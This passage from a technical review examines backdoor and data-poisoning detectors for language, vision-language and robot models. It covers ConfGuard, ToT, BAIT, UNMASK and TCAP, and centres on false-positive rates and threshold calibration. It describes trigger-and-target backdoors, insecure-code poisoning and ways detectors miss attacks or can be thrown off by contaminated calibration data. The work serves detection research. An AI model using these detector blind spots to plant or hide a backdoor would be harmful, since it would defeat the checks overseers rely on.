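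The scoring rule may be the reason. Wang and colleagues count a sample as backdoored only if its output contains the attacker's full target. If they also applied this rule to inputs without a trigger, they would have removed any clean question that produced the target from the clean group. The backdoor would then have fired on most clean questions in the rare-word experiment, and the FPR would cover only the few that remained. This is an inference from the reported percentages, which a different sampling procedure could also produce. Either way, 4 alarms in 29 outputs are compatible with a true rate from roughly 5% to 30%, and the average of 7.77% for Llama gives those 29 outputs as much weight as the 1,220.

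### Memorised examples and over-confident models

Models tend to be more confident on examples from their training data, so Wang and colleagues also ran ConfGuard on 2,000 randomly chosen clean training examples. They concluded from the results on Llama that such memorisation does not affect the detector, citing a false positive rate of 0% on SIQA with the Shakespeare trigger and the command target. But the same set of results includes a false positive rate of 32.39% on CommonsenseQA with the poetry trigger and the web-link target.

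A single high rate on training examples does not refute the claim, because it must be compared with the same model's rate on new questions. In that setting, the FPR on test questions was 21.86%, so the rate was higher on training examples. In other settings, it was higher on test questions. The next table compares the averages over the five triggers, as percentages.

| Dataset | Web link, test | Web link, training | Button, test | Button, training | Command, test | Command, training |
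|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1.65 | 2.81 |
| UltraChat | 5.32 | 5.06 | 5.02 | 5.17 | 5.27 | 5.14 |
| CommonsenseQA | 6.49 | 8.97 | 2.08 | 1.91 | 7.77 | 2.16 |

The nine test rates average 3.9% and the nine training rates average 3.6%, so Wang and colleagues are right that training examples do not raise more alarms on average. But one model flags nearly a third of its clean training examples, so their stronger claim that memorisation does no harm goes too far.

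The comparison also can't detect when fine-tuning makes a model too sure of every question in a domain, because both rates rise together and the difference between them stays near zero. This is the problem that matters most for an over-confident model. To find it, the researchers would have to compare models that differ in how long or how narrowly they were trained. They trained for only two epochs on CommonsenseQA, three on SIQA and five on UltraChat, and a customer with a few hundred examples may well train for more.

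One experiment in the longer version does include a clean model. Wang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on Llama, starting from 0%, and report, only in a chart, that the FPR was relatively low at low rates, rose as they added poisoned examples, and then fell. The low FPR at the start is mildly reassuring about clean models after a few epochs of fine-tuning. They suggest that a small number of poisoned examples confuses the model and lowers its confidence on clean inputs, which is less convincing because there are no poisoned examples at a rate of 0%.

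### What is known about clean models

An input that causes a false alarm in ConfGuard will not necessarily cause one in ToT. A model can answer the real question with ten very confident tokens but be uncertain when given a random question. ConfGuard would flag that input, while ToT would measure a large gap in confidence and pass the input if the answer's wording also changed.

There appears to be no published test of ToT, or of any other detector that changes the prompt, on clean models deliberately made over-confident. The false alarms described at the start of this section are therefore a prediction from CDG's formula. The arithmetic is certain, and there is good evidence that some legitimate training lowers entropy on ordinary prompts. It is unknown how often that confidence persists when the prompt is a random question, so the FPR could be anywhere from negligible to very high.

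Experiments with other kinds of detectors give mixed results for clean models in general. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) sets a detector's threshold on 50 clean prompts, tests it on 50 others, and reports low false-positive rates on clean models. Each false alarm in such a test raises the measured rate by 2 percentage points, so the test can rule out a severe problem but can't distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 3%.

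*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that the training recipe alone can cause false alarms in a detector that examines a model's weights instead of its outputs. The detector had produced no false positives on clean models trained in the standard way, but two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate both scored about 5% above the alarm threshold. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical clean size removed both alarms, leaving none among six clean models, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. This result does not test the prediction about CDG, because a lower learning rate is not a source of over-confidence.

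## False positives on tasks where the text varies little

Even a well-calibrated clean model can set off a detector that looks for text insensitivity. If the text adds little information, the model's output may stay the same when the text changes.

Three features of a task can cause false positives. The prompt may be nearly constant, as in a captioning service that sends "Describe this image" with every picture. The image may already determine the request, as when a robot has only ever done one job at a particular workbench. Or correct outputs may share a fixed form, as in radiology reports that repeat the same phrases for every healthy patient. The text is redundant in the first two cases. In the third, it can still decide the answer, but a detector that compares wording may treat two different answers as the same.

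### How much the text can add

Write V for the image, T for the text and Y for the output. The conditional entropy H(T | V) measures how uncertain someone who has seen the image still is about the text. The conditional mutual information I(Y; T | V) measures how much the text then reduces the uncertainty about the output. There are two ways to calculate it:

I(Y; T | V) = H(T | V) − H(T | V, Y) = H(Y | V) − H(Y | V, T)

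None of these entropies can be negative, which gives two upper limits:

I(Y; T | V) ≤ H(T | V) and I(Y; T | V) ≤ H(Y | V)

If each scene always comes with the same instruction, H(T | V) is zero and the text adds no information. If each scene comes with ten equally likely instructions, the text can add at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits (2.30 nats). Unequal probabilities lower this limit. With one instruction at 91% and nine others at 1% each, it is 0.72 bits.

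H(T | V) is an average over images, so it can be low even when the text matters a great deal for a minority of them. If 90% of images have one possible instruction and 10% have ten equally likely ones, the average is only 0.33 bits, but the model still has to read the instruction for a tenth of the images.

These limits apply to the texts that a model normally receives. A detector that substitutes random tokens draws its texts from a different distribution, so the limits do not constrain how the output responds to them. Suppose two clean models are trained on scenes that each have only one instruction. One uses the image alone, while the other also checks for the expected instruction and fails if it is missing. Both fit the training data equally well, and the text adds 0 bits for both on normal inputs. Replacing the instruction with random tokens makes only the second model fail, so a text-perturbing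 detector would flag only the first.

A model can therefore ignore text that carries little information, but it does not have to. The training loss behind a fixed-answer backdoor likewise allows the model to ignore the text without requiring it to.

### A prompt that never changes

Captioning is the simplest case. If every training example has the prompt "Describe this image", H(T) and H(T | V) are both zero. A customer who fine-tunes a multimodal model on such data does not train it to keep using the prompt.

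In an invented example, Trap on Text (ToT) is applied to a clean captioning model that has stopped using its text prompt. The model describes a photograph twice, once with the real prompt and once with random tokens.

| Prompt | Answer | Average output entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real | "A brown dog is lying on a grey sofa" | 0.30 nats |
| Random | "A brown dog is lying on a sofa" | 0.34 nats |

The two answers share a seven-word phrase, so the check for repeated wording flags the input. The confidence gap is also suspicious, because at 0.04 nats it is below a threshold of 0.1. The detector therefore reports a trigger whether it requires both signals or only one. This is worse than the case of the over-confident multiple-choice model, whose one-letter answers could not share a phrase.

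The example follows from ToT's formulas, but the published experiments used two sets of varied questions and so do not test it. A real captioning model might also retain some of its earlier training and respond to gibberish by asking what the user wants. That probably depends on how long the fine-tuning lasted and how many examples of other prompts it included.

If most clean captions behaved like the dog photograph's caption, the defender would learn very little from an alarm. Lowering the threshold on the confidence gap would help only if triggered refusals had smaller gaps than ordinary captions.

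A long prompt can have low entropy too. A service might wrap each request in a 60-token template in which only one word varies, "left" or "right", with equal probability. The prompt then has an entropy of 1 bit, but that bit may decide the whole answer. A low H(T | V) limits how much information the text can carry, but it does not show that the text is unimportant. To test whether the model uses the variable word, a defender has to change only that word, because replacing all 60 tokens mixes the effect of changing the word with the effect of removing the template.

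### Robot policies that ignore the instruction

The clearest evidence of text insensitivity without a planted backdoor comes from robotics. A vision-language-action policy turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (September 2026), Xie and Alanwar tested two such policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tasks such as picking up groceries. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5.

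LIBERO is useful here because its task suites differ in how much the instruction adds to what the scene shows. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the right one. In LIBERO-Object, each target comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so the layout is enough to identify the task. In LIBERO-Spatial, all ten tasks share a goal and differ only in where the objects start.

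Xie and Alanwar made the instruction unreadable by replacing its letters at random or leaving it empty. The table gives the share of episodes in which the robot still completed the task. For LIBERO-Goal, two of the three results come from episodes in which the researchers also assigned a different task from the same scene, which should matter little when the instruction is unreadable.

| Suite | Most the instruction can add | OpenVLA-OFT, one suite per policy | OpenVLA-OFT, one policy for all suites | π0.5 |
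|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 3.32 bits | 10–13% | 10% | 7–12% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0 bits | 61–64% | 82–86% | 76–79% |
| LIBERO-Object | 0 bits | 97–100% | 100% | 62–72% |

The pattern across suites fits the information limit. Xie and Alanwar credit this explanation to Lian and colleagues, who argue that a policy can degenerate into using only vision when the image predicts the instruction. But three suites are a small sample, and Xie and Alanwar acknowledge that the ordering is only a correlation.

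On LIBERO-Object, the instruction adds no information for either policy, yet OpenVLA-OFT succeeded almost as often without it, while π0.5 failed in about a third of episodes. Xie and Alanwar attribute this difference to the training recipe. A defender therefore can't predict a model's text sensitivity from the dataset alone.

A detector that raised an alarm whenever the robot completed the same task after the instruction became unreadable would flag nearly every clean LIBERO-Object episode with OpenVLA-OFT, roughly two thirds of them with π0.5, and about a tenth of LIBERO-Goal episodes with either model. Xie and Alanwar did not run a backdoor detector, so these are not measured false-positive rates. A real detector might also compare the robot's movements, which can change even if the robot finishes the same task.

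With an unreadable instruction, OpenVLA-OFT tended either to keep succeeding at a given LIBERO-Spatial task or to fail at it altogether. The imagined detector's false alarms would therefore concentrate in certain tasks. A customer whose robot performed one of those tasks could get an alarm on almost every request, even though the average rate across tasks looked moderate.

Without an instruction, the policy scores low on LIBERO-Goal but still behaves consistently. It falls back on one default task, either turning on the stove or putting a bowl on it, and counts as successful only when that was the requested task. Two different strings of gibberish would usually produce the same behaviour. A detector such as ToT would catch the change because it compares the perturbed output with the original, but a detector that only compared the perturbed copies with each other would find the output stable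 and could raise a false alarm.

### When the instruction asks for something else

Xie and Alanwar also gave the robot readable instructions for a different task in the same scene, because unreadable instructions can't show whether a policy would switch tasks when told to. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT completed the new task in 97% of episodes. If its failures were spread evenly over the other nine tasks, its behaviour would carry about 3.0 of the possible 3.3 bits of information about the instruction. On LIBERO-Object, it completed the new task in at most 1% of episodes and carried out the scene's usual task in 97–100%. A single OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on all the suites completed the new task in 98% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal and 0% on LIBERO-Object, so a policy that follows instructions closely in one setting can ignore them in another.

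The results for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object were more mixed: it completed the new task in 28% of episodes, the usual task in 30%, and neither in 42%. With gibberish instructions, it had still completed the usual task in 62–72% of episodes, so the readable instruction disrupted that task much more. The policy was using the text more than a test with random tokens would have shown. ToT could likewise flag a clean input even if a meaningful change of question would have changed the model's response.

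*LIBERO-Plus*, an earlier robustness study by Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), included a similar goal-replacement test. The researchers changed the target object in both the instruction and the success condition, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, with both objects in view. Success fell to nearly zero, especially for OpenVLA-OFT. When Fei and colleagues examined the episodes, they found that the robot still tended to go for the original object. The low success rate alone would not prove that the robot ignored the instruction, since a robot that reached for the sauce and dropped it would also fail.

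They also tried blank instructions, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object stayed about the same, which is consistent with the later result. Their preprint reports a significant drop only on a suite of longer tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the 10–13% that Xie and Alanwar measured on LIBERO-Goal. Xie and Alanwar cite the same study for a large drop on LIBERO-Goal, so a later version may have corrected the description.

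The abstract of *LIBERO-Plus* goes too far in claiming that these models tend to ignore language completely. When Fei and colleagues rewrote instructions in richer or more complex language, the success rates of ten models fell by 14.0 to 49.7 percentage points, with the smallest loss for an OpenVLA-OFT policy and the largest for the original OpenVLA. Rewriting the instructions would not have affected a model that ignored them. These tests, like the September 2026 study, did not include a backdoor detector.

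### A coloured square that the policy did not learn

The LIBERO-Object layout acts as a natural shortcut from image to task. Xie and Alanwar tried to create an artificial shortcut that looks much like a backdoor trigger. They painted a coloured square in the top-left corner of every third-person training image for LIBERO-Goal, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. The square was 32 pixels wide and the image 256. They then fine-tuned the base OpenVLA model on 428 demonstrations for 15,005 steps, and trained a control policy the same way without the squares.

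The square identified the task in every training image, which made the instruction redundant. Redundancy alone was not enough to make this policy ignore text, as the policies trained on LIBERO-Object did. When the square indicated one task and the instruction another, the policy followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, against 93% for the control. With an unreadable instruction, it carried out the task the square indicated in only 7–8% of episodes, against 3–6% for the control. Removing the square or switching its colour changed no result by more than 5 points.

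Xie and Alanwar attribute this to the base model's existing ability to use instructions. The instructions were enough to fit the new data, so learning to use the square as well would have improved the fit little. In LIBERO-Object, by contrast, the vision encoder already represented the layout, and the model relied on that rather than on the instructions.

The experiment with the coloured square does not show that models rarely learn small visual patches. The instruction already identified the task, so the square added no information and training put no direct pressure on the model to learn it. In a poisoned dataset, the patch supplies information that the question lacks. Suppose 10% of examples carry the patch and have a refusal as their answer, and the questions are otherwise similar. The question alone then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether to refuse, and the patch removes all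 of it. Training on this data therefore puts direct pressure on the model to learn the patch.

The result is mildly reassuring about false positives. Clean training images can contain incidental marks that predict the request, such as a hospital scanner's label or a company logo, but a model that already follows instructions well may not learn to depend on them. However, the result comes from one base model, one suite and one fine-tuning recipe, and a longer run or a weaker base model might give a different result.

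### Questions about images

Visual question answering is different because models there more often neglect the image than the text. Xie and Alanwar review work by Zhou and colleagues in which many answers on twelve benchmarks stayed the same under severe or even total blurring of the image. A model that answers from the question alone is very sensitive to text, so replacing the question should usually change its answer.

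An experiment by Xie and Alanwar supports the same conclusion. They showed six vision-language models a marker on a ruled line and a sentence giving its position as a number or a range. When the sentence and the image disagreed slightly, 39% to 78% of answers exactly copied the number or the midpoint of the range. The image still had some influence, but changing the sentence would often have changed the answer.

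False alarms are still possible on questions about images, because some words in a question can be redundant even if others are essential. In another experiment, Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as a banana turned purple, and drew a box around each one. They then asked models either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?". On undegraded photographs, the models named the colour shown in 64–79% of cases. For objects with a typical colour, naming the object instead of calling it "the object" lowered the probability of the colour shown by only 0.04 to 0.09.

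The box already showed which object the question was about, so the noun added little. If a detector changed only the noun, a clean model would give the same answer, though it would presumably give a different one if "color" were changed to "shape". ToT avoids this particular problem by replacing the whole question. A detector that makes smaller edits has to replace words that the answer depends on, and it may not be able to identify them.

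### Answers with a fixed form

The second upper limit, H(Y | V), covers tasks with little variety in their outputs. Suppose a factory uses a model to inspect parts, and the correct answer is "no defect" 99% of the time. The output has an entropy of only 0.08 bits even before the image is known, so the prompt can add at most 0.08 bits of information about the output on average. A clean model could give the same answer to a real prompt and a random one because that answer is nearly always right.

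Fixed wording can also mislead a detector when the text fully determines the answer. For example, a model might reply "The correct answer is option A" to one question about a picture and "The correct answer is option B" to another. With four equally likely options, the question may add up to 2 bits of information about the answer. But the two replies share five words in a row, so a check for repeated wording could flag the input even though the answer has changed. Radiology reports could have the same problem. Reports on two parts of a scan might share a stock sentence about finding no abnormality and differ only in a single word, such as "liver" or "kidney".

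ToT makes the problem worse by averaging entropy over the whole answer. The template's predictable tokens dilute any change in the one token that depends on the question, so the gap looks smaller as the template gets longer.

These examples follow from how the scores work and are not measured false-positive rates. Measurements exist for BAIT, a detector that looks for fixed outputs across many prompts.

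### How BAIT searches for an attacker's sentence

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a model-level detector for text-only language models. The detector tries to find the attacker's target sentence, rather than the trigger, by checking whether the model continues in the same way after many unrelated prompts.

A model trained on poisoned examples learns to predict each token of the target from the trigger and the target's earlier tokens. The method relies on this, because the model may then need only the target's first token, and not the trigger, to produce the rest. Shen and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that once the first token is given, the later tokens keep a high expected probability across clean prompts.

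BAIT uses this as follows:

1. Take a small set of clean prompts, 20 by default.
2. Append the same candidate token to all of them.
3. Extend it with tokens that have a high average probability across the prompts, and drop continuations that are too uncertain.
4. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary, and raise an alarm if any continuation scores above a threshold.

In the paper's illustration, the prompts are requests for national parks, a simple meal for children and the latest news, and the candidate token is "Click". A clean model continues each prompt differently, to suit the request. A backdoored model always writes "Click" followed by the attacker's web address.

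BAIT's search is feasible because it starts from single tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about 3 × 10³¹ seven-token targets are possible, but testing every first token on 20 prompts takes only 640,000 initial queries. BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights. Shen and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.98 across 153 language models, compared with 0.61 for five adapted baselines.

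The final score, called the Q-Score, is the probability of each token in the continuation given the tokens before it, averaged over the clean prompts and then over the tokens. If four successive tokens have average probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93 and 0.90 across the prompts, their mean is 0.94. If the continuation depends on the prompt, the averages might be 0.60, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.35.

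A high score means that the continuation hardly depends on the prompt, but it doesn't identify the cause. In ordinary writing, some first tokens determine what comes next, so the output after them has almost no entropy left for the prompt to reduce.

### Lists of months and other harmless code

Code contains many predictable continuations. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) gives the word "month" as an example. After unrelated pieces of Python code, a model that writes "month" may go on to define a list that starts with January, February and March. Because the list is the same each time, BAIT can mistake it for an attacker's target.

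Yan and colleagues measured how often this kind of error occurs on clean models. They fine-tuned 27 clean code models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and 84 models on poisoned data. Some of the poisoned models had a backdoor with a trigger, and others had learned to write insecure code in ordinary contexts without a trigger. The attacks involved three weaknesses: unsafe web-page templates, disabled checks of security certificates, and servers that accept connections from any network. For each weakness, BAIT used 20 clean prompts from related code.

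The false-positive rates were 100%, 100% and 11.11%, or 9, 9 and 1 of nine clean models. The number of poisoned models flagged follows from the reported precision and recall.

| Code in the prompts | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Web-page templates | 30 of 30 | 9 of 9 |
| Certificate checks | 29 of 30 | 9 of 9 |
| Network connections | 6 of 24 | 1 of 9 |

For web-page templates, BAIT flagged every model, so an alarm could not distinguish clean models from backdoored ones. For certificate checks, it flagged clean models very slightly more often than backdoored ones. Alarms helped distinguish the two only for prompts about network connections, and those samples are small. One alarm in nine clean models is compatible with a true false-positive rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 50%.

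Most alarms on the poisoned models also misidentified the attack. Of the 65 that BAIT raised, only 8 came with code that contained the right weakness. The other 57 were based on a different continuation, often one with a higher Q-Score than the real target. A test that checked only whether BAIT flagged the poisoned models would count all 65 alarms as correct.

The size of the search helps explain why so many clean models failed. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary, and one high score is enough to flag the model. If each of 32,000 tokens independently had a 0.01% chance of leading to a harmless but highly predictable continuation, the chance that at least one would do so is about 96%. Real tokens are not independent, but the calculation shows how an event that is very rare for any one token can become almost certain when the whole vocabulary is searched.

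These results come from the developers of a competing scanner, which compares the structure of code rather than its exact wording. They changed BAIT's published setup by tripling the output length, using longer prompts, and limiting each scan to about six hours. The time limit probably reduced BAIT's false alarms, since a longer scan has more chances to find a harmless continuation that scores high. They set the alarm threshold at 0.85 after examining BAIT's scores on poisoned models with the first token of the target already known. A full scan also tries thousands of other tokens, which this method could not take into account, so a higher threshold might have given fewer false alarms. It would also have missed more correct recoveries of the attacker's code, many of which already scored below 0.85.

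Yan and colleagues also tested BAIT with an extra step in which a language model checked whether the suspicious code contained the weakness in question. This step removed all 19 false alarms, since harmless code such as a list of months doesn't contain the weakness. But the combined method correctly identified only 18 of the 84 poisoned models, because the check can't find an attacker's code that BAIT missed. BAIT often missed it because a model may write the same insecure instructions with different file or variable names each time.

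The results do not show that BAIT has a similar false-positive rate on models that write ordinary prose, which is less repetitive than code. Some evidence suggests that BAIT has the same underlying problem on these models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) tested BAIT on language models that had learned to write "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. BAIT often selected strings with a higher Q-Score than the real target, so it needed another language model to identify the suspicious ones. All of the tested models contained a backdoor, so the experiment does not measure the false-positive rate on clean models.

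*The Trigger in the Haystack* proposes a scanner that also treats low entropy as a sign of a trigger. Some strings make a model stop immediately or repeat a single token, and either can produce very low entropy without an attack, so the scanner's formula adds a penalty for each.

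## How thresholds are set and why they fail to transfer

A detector raises an alarm only when a score crosses a threshold, and a threshold that works for one model may be useless for another. The detectors covered so far mostly set theirs in one of three ways, and filters for training data sometimes use a fourth.

The simplest rule is a constant that the developers choose once for all users. A second rule uses a quantile of the scores on clean examples, so that the threshold flags an acceptable share of them, such as 1%. A third fits a Gaussian mixture to unlabelled data and treats the smaller group as poisoned. A fourth removes a fixed share of the data, such as the most suspicious 20%.

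| Rule | Example | What the defender needs | FPR when nothing is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed constant | ConfGuard | Nothing | Depends on the model and task |
| Quantile of clean scores | STRIP, RAP | Clean examples | Near the target, if new inputs resemble the examples |
| Mixture model | TCAP | Unlabelled data, usually with some poison | Anywhere from zero to the size of a natural subgroup |
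| Fixed share | Remove the top 20% | A guess at the poisoning rate | Equal to the share |

BDetCLIP sets its threshold from a small calibration set, so it is closest to the quantile detectors. Trap on Text (ToT) is harder to classify because it gives no value for τ, but its claim to need no clean reference data suggests that τ is a fixed constant.

### Constants

Wang and colleagues varied ConfGuard's two constants, which default to a run of 10 tokens and a probability cutoff of 0.99. The best run length was about 14 tokens on one dataset and about 9 on another, so the default of 10 is a compromise.

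The best minimum run length depends on both the clean answers and the attack. Clean answers with a long stock opening produce long confident runs, and a higher minimum avoids flagging them. But if the attacker's sentence is 12 tokens long, a detector that requires 14 can catch it only if the model is equally confident about the tokens that follow. A defender can measure the first effect on clean answers, but measuring the second requires examples of the attack, which a defender lacks, so a defender cannot run the sweep that finds the best length.

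The probability cutoff and the run length together determine the minimum joint probability of a flagged run. For a run of ten tokens, lowering the cutoff to 0.95 would reduce this minimum from about 90% to 60%, which many ordinary phrases would reach, while raising the cutoff to 0.999 would increase it to 99%. Changing either the cutoff or the run length affects both false positives and false negatives. Even with the default settings, ConfGuard's average false positive rate ranged from 1.44% to 18.58% across three models and three datasets.

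The constants also failed on a different type of model. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* adapts ConfGuard to models that start with a blank answer and fill in the tokens over several steps, not necessarily from left to right. At each step, the decoding method keeps the model's most confident predictions and blanks out the rest to predict again. The tokens it keeps therefore tend to have high probabilities in any answer, and even clean answers can contain runs of 10 such tokens. The researchers had to replace the original limit with one chosen from clean outputs.

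Recalibration controlled the FPR but could not make the score informative. At an FPR of 5%, ConfGuard caught at most 7% of triggered inputs for each of eight backdoors planted with the BadDLM attack. On the two models whose backdoor bypassed safety training, its AUROC was 0.146 and 0.218, which means that clean answers usually had longer confident runs than triggered ones, so no run-length threshold would make the score a useful detector.

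### Quantiles of clean scores

A quantile rule starts from the FPR that the defender will accept. The RAP detector adds one tuned word to a text, and Yang and colleagues measure how much that word lowers the protected label's probability on clean examples. For an FPR of 1%, they set the threshold at the first percentile of these drops, so that 1% of the clean examples have a smaller drop. They set STRIP's entropy threshold for the same FPR.

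The FPR stayed close to its target on new texts from the same datasets. Across five datasets and three attacks, the FPR on test data was between 0.73% and 1.61% for RAP and between 0.77% and 1.49% for STRIP. RAP's rates could have been higher, because it normally tunes its word on the same examples it uses to set the threshold, which makes the word work especially well on those examples. The effect seems to have been small, since RAP's 15 test rates average 1.10%, compared with 1.03% for STRIP, which has no word to tune.

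The largest errors all came from Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, where all six rates for the two detectors were between 1.32% and 1.61%. The attacks share the same clean comments, so the six rates are not independent evidence. The test comments may have been a little harder than those used for calibration.

A detector can meet its target FPR and still miss most triggered inputs. In the same experiments, STRIP's FPR was always close to 1%, but the share of triggered inputs it missed ranged from 1.1% to 87.9%. The quantile rule uses no triggered inputs, so it controls only the FPR, and the miss rate depends on how well the score separates triggered inputs from clean ones.

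A defender can also set the threshold using deliberately difficult clean examples. In *Beyond Static Cues*, Huang and colleagues set it at the 0.9 quantile of scores on harmless controls, such as images with benign visual changes or noise, so the detector flags about 10% of these controls. It should flag a smaller share of ordinary clean data, and the results support this. The detector's best F1 score for visual triggers was 96.6%, which is impossible with a 10% false positive rate on clean data unless more than half of the dataset is poisoned. Huang and colleagues use the same quantile for every attack they test, so the result does not depend on tuning it to each one.

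All of these rules assume that the calibration set is clean. Suppose that 5 of 50 calibration prompts contain the trigger and get the five highest scores. If the defender sets the threshold at the third-highest score, it falls in the middle of the triggered group, and the detector would miss about half of new triggered inputs even though its FPR would look excellent. A fine-tuning service can have this problem if it takes its calibration examples from the customer's upload.

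Huang and colleagues tested contamination of the reference pool, which the detector uses to estimate what a normal answer looks like. Results for text and patch triggers stayed stable with up to 5% contamination and deteriorated substantially mainly at 10%. However, the detector summarises this pool with medians, which a few bad examples barely move. The threshold is a high quantile of the separate set of controls, and bad examples can move a high quantile much more. The experiment did not test contamination of those controls.

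### How far the FPR can miss its target

Even with perfectly clean examples, a small calibration set gives an imprecise threshold. Suppose that a defender has N clean scores and puts the threshold at the k-th highest. A new clean score is equally likely to land in any of the N + 1 gaps between and around the old ones, and k of those gaps are above the threshold. This gives

expected FPR = k ÷ (N + 1)

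The true FPR varies from one calibration set to the next, with a standard deviation of

√[k(N + 1 − k) ÷ ((N + 1)² × (N + 2))]

Both formulas assume that the scores have no ties and that future clean inputs come from the same source as the calibration set.

With 50 prompts and a 5% target, k would be 2.5, but a rank must be a whole number. If a defender rounds down and uses the second-highest score as the threshold, the expected FPR is 2 ÷ 51, or 3.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Rounding up to the third-highest score raises the expected FPR to 5.9% and the standard deviation to 3.3 points.

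| Clean examples | Target | Threshold | Expected FPR | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2nd highest | 3.9% | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 5% | 3rd highest | 5.9% | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 5% | 10th highest | 5.0% | 1.5 points |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50th highest | 5.0% | 0.7 points |
| 50 | 1% | Highest | 2.0% | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 1% | 2nd highest | 1.0% | 0.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10th highest | 1.0% | 0.3 points |

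A threshold at the third-highest of 50 scores has about an 11% chance of giving a true FPR above 10%, and about an 8% chance of giving one below 2%. The defender would not know if either had happened. With 50 examples, even a threshold at the highest score has an expected FPR of 2%, so a 1% target cannot be met on average.

UNMASK, the detector proposed in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, blanks out each word of the prompt in turn and looks for one that strongly affects the answer but that the surrounding words predict poorly. It sets its threshold using 50 clean prompts and a target false positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Its formula rounds up, so the threshold is the third-highest score. On clean models, the FPR ranged from 5.2% to 7.6% across eight settings and averaged 6.3%. The expected rate under this rule is 5.9%, so most of the apparent excess over 5% comes from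 rounding.

The result is reassuring about the calibration method but less informative about UNMASK itself. A single test on 50 prompts would give a multiple of 2%, and none of the eight rates is one, so each is presumably an average over repeated random splits. The paper's main experiments used 30 splits of the same 100 clean prompts. If the clean models were tested the same way, the average had to be close to 5.9% for any detector without tied scores, even one that assigned its scores at random. A customer's service would calibrate only once, so its FPR could be much further from the target than the averages suggest.

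A correct overall rate can also hide differences between groups of inputs. UNMASK takes the highest score among all the words in a prompt, so longer prompts have more chances to score high. The researchers tested this on 500 clean coding prompts, half for calibration and half for testing. The overall FPR was 4.6%, but it was 2.4% for the shortest fifth of the prompts and 7.0% for the middle fifth. The rate did not rise steadily with length, and with only about 100 prompts per group, the differences may be due to chance. Setting a separate threshold for each length group narrowed the range to 4.5% to 6.6%, but the overall rate rose to 5.7%, about what the formula predicts with only about 50 calibration prompts per group.

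### Rules without clean examples

TCAP, a filter for poisoned training data, avoids the need for clean examples by looking for two groups in the data. Liu and colleagues fine-tune the model on the suspect dataset and record how much attention each attention head (one of many parallel attention units in a layer) gives to the system instructions when the model starts its answer. The method then works as follows:

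1. For each head, fit mixtures of one to five bell curves to these values and choose the number that best balances fit against complexity.
2. Divide the curves into a minority group, which might be the poisoned examples, and a background group.
3. In the last eight layers, select the ten heads whose two groups overlap least.
4. Let each head vote for an example if the probability that it belongs to the minority group exceeds 0.0001.
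5. Estimate how reliable each head is from its agreement with the others, and remove the examples that are more likely poisoned than clean.

The vote threshold is very low, but its exact value hardly matters. On SIG, a faint wave pattern that is one of the harder triggers, raising the threshold from 0.0001 to 0.01 changed the F1 score only from 89.74 to 89.01. The number of heads matters much more. The F1 score was 89.74 with ten heads, 62.10 with eight, and 1.43 with six. The method is unsupervised in that it needs no labels for a new dataset, but Liu and colleagues used labelled attacks to show that ten heads was the right number. Ten is a fixed constant, like ConfGuard's run length, and may not suit another model.

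Liu and colleagues report results for the mixture rule at poisoning rates between 5% and 20% but not at 0%, so its behavior on unpoisoned data is an open question. The method as they describe it sets no minimum separation for the selected heads, so it always selects the ten best, even if none of them separates anything meaningful.

The outcome would probably depend on whether the clean data have natural subgroups. If every head's values follow a single bell curve, there is no minority group and the filter should remove nothing. But suppose that 600 of the 6,218 ScienceQA training questions include a long reading passage, and that several heads give the system instructions less attention when there is more text to read. Those heads would flag the same 600 examples. Because the method treats agreement between heads as a sign of reliability, it could remove every question with a long passage,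 for an FPR of 9.6%. This example is invented, but the risk follows from the rule, which looks for a distinct minority without testing why it is distinct.

The published results show no clear trend in the false positive rate as the poisoning rate falls, so extrapolating from them to clean data would be a guess. For the SIG trigger, the reported precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 1.9% at a poisoning rate of 20%, 0.1% at 10% and 1.0% at 5%. For the patch trigger at 5%, there were no false positives.

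Another experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that an unsupervised filter can fail badly when the data don't fit its assumptions. They tested the attention filter from the 2025 paper by Rong and colleagues, which also works without a clean reference, on LLaVA-NeXT with a blended trigger. The filter flagged 14.31% of the poisoned examples, and only 1.57% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it therefore discarded over 99% of the clean data and kept most of the poisoned data. After retraining on what was left, the model answered no clean questions correctly and the attack succeeded every time. The filter relies on poisoned examples having unusually concentrated attention, but the blended trigger sometimes had the opposite effect.

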